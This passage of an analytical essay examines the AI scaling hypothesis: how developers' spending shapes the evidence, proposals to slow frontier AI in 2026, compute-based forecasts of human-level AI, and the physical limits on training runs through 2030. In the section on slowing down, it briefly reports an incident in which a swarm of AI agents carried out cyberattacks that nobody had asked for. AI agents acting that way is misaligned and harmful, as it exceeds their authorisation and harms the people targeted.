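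The same dependence makes company behaviour evidence about the technology. With these numbers, learning that companies had stopped should lower the probability of the premise from 70 to 37 per cent (14 out of 38), and learning that they had paid for the full increase should raise it to 90 per cent. The drop to 37 per cent is justified only if they stopped because of the results. If a court order or a war over chip supplies would have stopped them whatever the results, the probability should stay at 70 per cent.

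Spending on scaling depends only loosely on technical results. Companies fund scaling from revenue or from investors who hope for revenue, and a model can improve exactly as predicted without attracting enough customers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion, while many businesses are struggling to adopt AI. They warn that companies may sharply cut back on scaling if the investments don't generate revenue. Shah and colleagues observe that investments at this scale require commitments that are costly to change, so companies might keep building for a year or two after the results had turned bad.

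### Companies decide which scales get tested

Spending decisions also limit what anyone can learn about how performance scales with compute. Scaling laws may not hold beyond the range of compute that developers have already tried, and testing them there requires a larger training run, which only a few companies can afford. If those companies all stopped at 10^27 FLOP, a claim about 10^29 FLOP would remain an extrapolation.

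Companies also choose what to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI released a chart of its models' pretraining loss by date since GPT-3.5. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence that pretraining was still improving, and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, outsiders can see how loss changed over time, f(C(t)), but can't recover f, the relationship between loss and compute.

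Judging scaling by when models are released can mislead, as GPT-4.5 shows. OpenAI discontinued it even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart of published losses as showing that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2, which came out between them, was barely better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. OpenAI had built a stronger pretrained model, withdrawn it, and then released models with weaker pretraining.

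GPT-4.5 is evidence that pretraining had not stalled by late 2025, since it was a larger model and had already achieved a lower loss. Someone who followed only OpenAI's main releases could still have concluded that it had. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5's larger size. Raschka recalls that most of the attention at the time was on reinforcement learning, and says pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring".

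GPT-4.5 supports the premise that more compute lowers the loss. But the case counts against the premise that making models larger remains the best use of a developer's money, at least for that period, since GPT-5 did better with what was probably less training compute. The withdrawal alone can't establish how much GPT-4.5 gained from the extra compute, because OpenAI has not published the model's training FLOP. It does show that a company can abandon a larger model even when the scaling law has held, simply because it has found a cheaper way to make a good product.

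### Slowing down because scaling works

In 2026 several AI leaders proposed slowing down for a very different reason, that progress was too fast. In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer.

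The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. In terms of the four combinations, he wants companies to move more slowly towards greater capabilities while the premise holds.

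Proposals like this can reverse the relationship between results and spending. In the example above, good results made companies more likely to keep scaling. If very good results also frighten companies or governments into restraint, the chance that companies keep scaling when the premise holds might fall from 80 per cent to, say, 50 per cent. A halt would then be much weaker evidence against the premise, lowering its probability from 70 per cent to 59 per cent instead of 37 per cent. Forecasters who treat every slowdown as a sign of disappointing technology would lower that probability too far.

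Amodei's explanation for the acceleration also makes the technical premise harder to separate from what companies do. If AI systems do more of the research, a more capable model leads to better methods, which shift f upwards for the next model. Capability could then rise quickly even with C(t) held flat, and a limit on compute would slow it less than the flat-spending example suggests.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting the result of training instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he presented the company's loss figures as a step towards a shared basis for pacing. His "common limits" would be based on log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities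 to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7, but doesn't know which ones. The proposal makes sense only if lower loss still brings new abilities, which is a version of the premise.

Developers can't get round a loss limit by finding more efficient pretraining methods, as they can with a compute limit. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the other uses 1,250, its loss is 0.56 per token, and it appears to be far past the limit. OpenAI staff replied that such differences were not hard to adjust for.

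In the comments on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised more basic objections: a limit on pretraining loss would leave later training stages unrestricted, developers would keep accumulating better algorithms while they waited, and a company could probably worsen its loss deliberately without much harm to the abilities it cared about. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on compute. Davidmanheim thought loss would be harder to game than most measures, but agreed a rule about pretraining alone would not be enough.

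By early December these were still mostly proposals, though Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. But Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself, since companies were racing for market share and investors' money and Anthropic was winning. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that policymakers' reactions were mixed, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the second essay was received coolly outside Anthropic. A forecaster therefore can't assume that public support for pacing will slow the growth of compute.

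If developers adopted a loss limit, people would need to read the evidence for scaling differently. Each company's published loss would fall to the agreed number and stay there until the developers reached their safety milestone. On a chart, that would look just like a model approaching the floor in the scaling law.

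## The view that more compute will carry AI to human level and beyond

If capability keeps rising with compute and reaches human level at some finite amount, a forecaster can predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much compute it requires and when a developer will have that much. Forecasters have estimated the compute required from the human brain, from a scaling law, and from the jumps in ability between earlier models, and each method relies on the scaling premise at a different step.

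### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the brain to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. A brain is evidence that some finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It's less clear what to count as the brain's training, so Cotra weighted six alternatives, called anchors. The research institute Epoch AI lists the anchors in a guide to the forecast.

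| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-scale network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
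| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. All the requirements assume 2020 methods.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

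F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait months. KP^α is the number of horizons of data that a model with P parameters needs, with K and α taken from a scaling law. The compute requirement is proportional to H, and Cotra considered values from one subjective second to several years plausible, so H was the largest source of uncertainty.

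Cotra then estimated how much compute developers could afford. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Comparing the compute required with the compute developers could afford gave a 10 per cent chance of TAI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

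This forecast relies on the scaling hypothesis in two ways. Cotra's central estimate of P was about 3 × 10^14, roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's parameter count, so the scaling law for data has to hold far beyond any model of the time. Cotra also had to assume that a network of that size, trained on that much data, would be transformative. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the scaling law, but they still depend on the second assumption.

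### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, replaced the brain with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss. They reasoned that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent. The part of the loss above the floor measures how easy it is to tell them apart, because it equals the average evidence per token about who wrote the text. With the default assumptions that Epoch AI later used for scientific papers, the calculation goes roughly like this:

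1. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor under the 2022 constants. An ideal judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average (in natural logarithms), so about 7 tokens are enough.
2. Human judges need more text. Epoch AI's median guess, based on a poll of its staff, was 53 times more, which makes about 370 tokens.
3. The model must fool the judge for longer than that. The midpoint of Epoch AI's range is about 21,000 tokens, so the loss has to come within 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or 0.0044, of the floor.
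4. Under the scaling law, the gap above the floor halves with every 90-fold increase in compute. Shrinking it from 0.25 to 0.0044 takes almost six halvings, which puts the requirement at about 10^35 FLOP.

Dwarkesh Patel used the same figure in a 2023 essay on whether scaling would work. The fourth step depends on the premise, because it requires the scaling law to hold up to more than 100 billion times Chinchilla's compute. Epoch AI published a review of the method that lists this among the method's key assumptions.

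The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If the model only had to fool the judge for 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the length of an average scientific paper, the requirement would fall to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Cutting the length by less than a factor of four cuts the compute by a factor of about 5,000. Using the 2024 re-fit of the scaling law instead of the original constants would lower the 10^35 figure to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

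Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound because a model can excel at a task without imitating people. For example, a Go program may play brilliantly but nothing like a human. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, which lowers an estimate of 10^35 to roughly 10^32. It then projected spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress in many simulations, and counted how often effective compute passed the requirement by each year. One version of the model gave a median of 2029, with a 10 per cent chance that TAI would arrive after 2084 or not at all. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes a version with a median of 2033.

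### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolates from past progress instead of estimating how many FLOP human-level AI would require. Aschenbrenner counted the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and likened the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, compute and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner concluded that at this rate a second jump of similar size would come by 2027, making human-level AI plausible by then. The series also predicts gains from "unhobbling", or giving models tools and letting them work as agents.

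A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument more briefly. According to the comment, AI's effective compute is on track to grow another 1,000- to 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, so AI should improve about as much as it did over the previous three years, which intuitively would make it smarter than people.

This view assumes that the next few orders of magnitude of compute will improve AI's abilities as much as the last few did. The level of ability that AI would then reach is also a matter of judgement. Researchers can use a scaling law to predict a model's loss, but nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude of compute separate a model with the ability of a high-school student from one with the ability of a professional researcher.

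The same growth could continue after AI reaches human level. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. Over a decade, that would give ten billion times more effective compute. They are less sure how much this would improve AI's abilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more compute than the last, exponential growth in compute would produce only steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially too. They add that progress could be faster than in either case if AI helps to improve AI.

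Part of the case for this view doesn't depend on the scaling hypothesis. Even if models stopped getting more capable, better hardware and more efficient algorithms could cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. That could transform the economy by making existing abilities cheap, but it is no reason to expect new ones.

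### Turning a requirement into a year

Once a forecaster has a requirement and a starting point, the rest is simple if growth is constant:

years needed = log(requirement / starting compute) / log(yearly growth)

If the requirement is Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020 fell short by a factor of 3 × 10^11, or 11.5 orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives recent annual growth rates of 3.6-fold for physical compute and threefold for better methods, for a total of 10.7-fold after rounding. At that rate, effective compute gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and would close the gap in about 11 years, in 2031.

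By 2031 the largest run would actually use about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the amount that Shah and colleagues cited as feasible by 2030. Better methods would multiply its effect by about 200,000, making it equivalent to a run of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Now suppose that the returns to scale change in 2027, when the example still has about 4.3 orders of magnitude to go.

| From 2027 onwards | Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement met |
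|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10.7× | 2031 |
| A hundredfold increase in compute helps only as much as a tenfold increase used to | 5.7× | 2033 |
| More compute brings no gains, but methods keep improving at the same rate | 3× | 2036 |
| More compute brings no gains, and methods improve by only 30 per cent a year | 1.3× | Mid-2060s |
| Neither brings any gains | None | Never |

If scaling fails but methods keep improving threefold a year, human-level AI is delayed by only five years. The delay grows to more than thirty years if progress in methods also slows, as it probably would if many of the gains came from scale-dependent algorithms.

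A hard limit on scaling would also make the unit of measurement unusable. If an older method stopped improving, no amount of extra compute could bring it level with a newer one, and "3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods" would no longer describe a level of ability. The third and fourth rows are therefore only rough guides to what would happen.

### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks late. Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander wrote in February 2026 that most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In a review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes the error mainly to one parameter, algorithmic progress. Alexander draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared later data with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms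 contributing 30 per cent a year. The later data showed 10.7-fold growth, with algorithms contributing 200 per cent.

Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives an expected growth in physical compute of about 2.8-fold. Using each rate in the worked example separates the two errors.

| Rates used | Physical compute | Methods | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 2041 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 2037 |
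| Only methods corrected | 2.8× | 3× | 2032 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3× | 2031 |

Correcting the methods alone removes nine of the ten years of error. Cotra's published median was later than 2041 partly because her forecast has growth slowing after 2025. From that point, the three trends multiplied together give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, since researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built, and warned that this parameter had received the least attention. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and a hard one. But even Hernandez and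 Brown's unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have moved the example only to 2037.

The forecast was also too confident. Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as what Alexander now considers the current median. Alexander, crediting Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says this was probably because the model used single values for important rates such as algorithmic progress, instead of ranges that could change over time. A range wide enough to include threefold yearly progress would have given much more probability to early dates.

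Alexander regards the episode as encouraging for such forecasting. When Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date of human-level AI moved to 2030, in line with current expectations. But many of those expectations rest on the same reasoning, so the agreement is weak evidence that 2030 is right. In the comments, one reader suggested that social pressure might have shaped the original answer, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, other inputs might have changed to keep the date respectable. The reply was that Cotra had little choice about that rate, because there was almost no other research to use.

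Shorter-range forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by several groups, including his own. Superforecasters (people with strong records of forecasting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

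| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
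| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and better agent software would all keep driving progress through 2028, and has since concluded that so far they have. This progress is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall by 2026. It is weaker evidence for the scaling hypothesis, because methods improved along with compute over the same period.

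Todd attributes some of the early errors to doubt that a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Another mistake was treating a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as small, when on a logarithmic trend it represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Epoch AI had similarly argued that extrapolating from what AI can already do underestimates progress on tasks it can't yet do at all. The mathematics results fit that argument well. Although AI's abilities surprised forecasters, most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

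### Extrapolating beyond the measured range

Critics object that these forecasts extend a trend far beyond the data, and then assume that some point on it is high enough. The Direct Approach is the easiest to check. Barnett and Besiroglu say that their estimate requires the scaling law to hold over many more orders of magnitude of compute, and that even the law's functional form might be wrong. The calculation above requires a loss within 0.0044 of the floor, but the 2022 and 2024 fits' estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, about thirty times as much, so those fits can't show when a model will get that close.

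The fitted floor may also differ from the true unpredictability of text, because it could partly reflect the limits of a particular architecture or training method. In that case a model could approach the floor and still write text that an expert would recognise as machine-written, so low loss would not imply human-level work even if loss kept following the fitted curve.

Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presents the dispute as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer argues that benchmark performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so it should continue to do so over the next eight. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. That impressive extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude, but the Direct Approach example requires eleven.

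The sceptic compared scaling to adding jet fuel to an aeroplane in the hope of reaching the moon. If the method is wrong, no amount will be enough. The believer asked why a hard limit should lie between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models had already developed common sense and some ability to reason. That answer has held up well. The sceptic also said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increased a model's underlying abilities, but by 2026 Todd listed it among the drivers of progress. Patel himself estimated a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce human-level AI by 2040.

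But the success since 2023 doesn't confirm the biological anchors assumption that enough compute would be sufficient. Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, and developers changed their methods as they scaled. Alexander reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened, and considers models that reason at length before answering too small a change to count. That judgement is debatable, since reinforcement learning and inference compute account for much of the recent progress. Yudkowsky also wasn't arguing for later dates, since he expected a new paradigm to arrive before the 2050s if the existing one was too slow.

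Holders of the view reply that the estimate of required compute doesn't need to be exact. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when TAI might arrive. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the date by only three years, and even the evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, would come within reach around 2037. But this depends on growth continuing for that long. The largest run would then need about 5 × 10^32 physical FLOP, over 2,000 times the amount that Shah and colleagues cited as feasible by 2030.

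Another reply is that betting on trends usually works. In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a defender of the method cites Moore's law (the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip), US GDP and the spread of solar panels. The defender adds that if progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, the chance of human-level AI within five to ten years is about two in three. Those examples are good reasons to expect a trend over time, such as growth in compute, to continue. They are weaker evidence of what a model will be able to do at a scale nobody has tried. The equal odds are also an assumption, and someone who thinks scaling could stop working entirely would give the slower outcome more weight and expect a much longer delay.

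## The view that scaling works but compute growth will slow

A forecaster can accept the scaling hypothesis and still expect slower progress, because developers may be unable to keep increasing compute at the recent rate. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases 625-fold in four years. If it only doubled each year, it would increase 16-fold in that time and take more than nine years to increase 625-fold. Using the 2022 constants and starting from Chinchilla, a 625-fold increase reduces the loss above the floor from 0.25 to 0.09, while a 16-fold increase reduces it only to 0.16.

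### What could limit a training run in 2030

Shah and colleagues' figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an August 2024 forecast. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Constraint | Estimated supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
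|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Minimum time per training step | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 W including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times longer, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much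 power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. All US data centres were using about 20 GW at the time.

Developers could probably afford that much power. Epoch AI estimated that even if they had to pay for new power plants, power would cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030. Getting it in time is harder, since transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and new US power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

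The bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging (joining processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory production. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Its median projection was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The estimate for data is less certain. The indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set. Because compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is less than half of the 2 × 10^29 in the study's conclusion. Epoch AI made up the difference with images and video, which it counted as roughly another 400 trillion tokens, though it was unsure how much they would improve a model's reasoning. It left out synthetic data generated by models,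 which might remove the limit but would require more compute.

The minimum time per step matters because a model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training data, so batches must be processed in order. Within a batch, each layer needs the previous layer's output, and chips need results from other chips. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little. With batches of 60 million tokens, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 14 million steps, or one every 1.7 seconds for nine months. Epoch AI put the unavoidable delay at up to about 400 microseconds per layer, so even a model with 1,000 layers would lose only about 0.4 seconds per step.

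Taking these limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue until then. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Where compute stands in late 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times larger.

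| Yearly growth after Grok 4 | Years for a 400-fold increase | Year a run reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.7 | 2029 |
| 4× | 4.3 | Late 2029 |
| 3× | 5.5 | Around the end of 2030 |
| 2× | 8.6 | 2034 |
| 1.4× | 17.8 | 2043 |

Developers may have trained larger models without publishing how much compute they used. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10^28 for those of 2028. Training compute would then grow nearly fourfold a year. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high.

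The supply of chips has kept pace with the 2024 forecast. World capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million, so it would have been impossible then even with every AI chip in the world. But Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly 600 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030, and the run would need only 3 or 4 per cent of that.

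Concentrating that many chips on one run is harder. In mid-2026 the largest known site, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW of power, and had cost $35 billion. At that price, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $1 trillion. If price-performance keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, the cost would fall to about $350 billion by 2030.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continued, the largest site would have 6 GW by about mid-2028 and 20 million H100-equivalents in 2029. Known construction plans imply slower growth in computing capacity, about 2.2-fold a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents for July, nothing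 larger until October 2027, and a site with 3.7 million by January 2028. This suggests that growth in the largest sites may slow, though the list may miss some sites. Training runs may not slow as much, because a developer can link several sites for one run.

Data may run short sooner than Epoch AI expected in 2024, because many developers now build sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models use compute more efficiently but need more text. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post from 2025, estimates that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens per active parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion, and repeating text more than about five times brings diminishing gains. A shortage of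 text would reduce the gains from additional compute, though developers could still use more of it.

### Why growth may slow

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. In a podcast recorded in 2025, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman explained why runs can't keep getting longer. A developer that waits before starting can use better chips and methods, and a finished run still needs months of further work before release. They considered three to six months a reasonable length for a run. They estimated that without longer runs, training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of fivefold, though they still expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

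Training also competes with other uses of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference, and in May 2026 it found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The leading developers could offset a shortage for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But a developer that started with a quarter of the world's compute and quadrupled its own each year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would be using all of it within three years.

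Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that investors will want to see what one cluster earns before they pay for a much bigger one. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be smaller, since xAI had built its first large cluster in 122 days.

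So far, spending on compute has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. But OpenAI forecasts that its data centre capacity will grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to somewhere in the low double digits of GW in 2027. That implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year over the previous two years.

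Spending can't keep tripling for long. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP by early 2026, and if it tripled every year it would exceed the whole of GDP within four years. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need outside finance or savings to keep building at that pace. Nevertheless, Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

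*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how fast training compute would grow if budgets stopped rising. Nesov estimated that a leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the last step improbable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, the computing power of training systems would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov projected for 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years.

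One commenter on the post argued that the slowdown would be milder, with compute growing about 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would shrink. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov replied that removing the margins would be a one-time saving of less than three years. Another commenter expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have.

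### From slower compute to later capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI capabilities. It measures those capabilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

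In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment period, this gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β measures how strongly progress in methods responds to compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute with fixed methods gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. In this model, a slowdown in compute growth slows progress in two ways, because developers have less compute for training and discover fewer improvements.

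Suppose the time horizon doubled every seven months while compute grew fivefold a year. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, the doubling time under the model would lengthen to about 16 months. Over four years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 8 hours instead of 116.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the results with a simple continuation of the trend.

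| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
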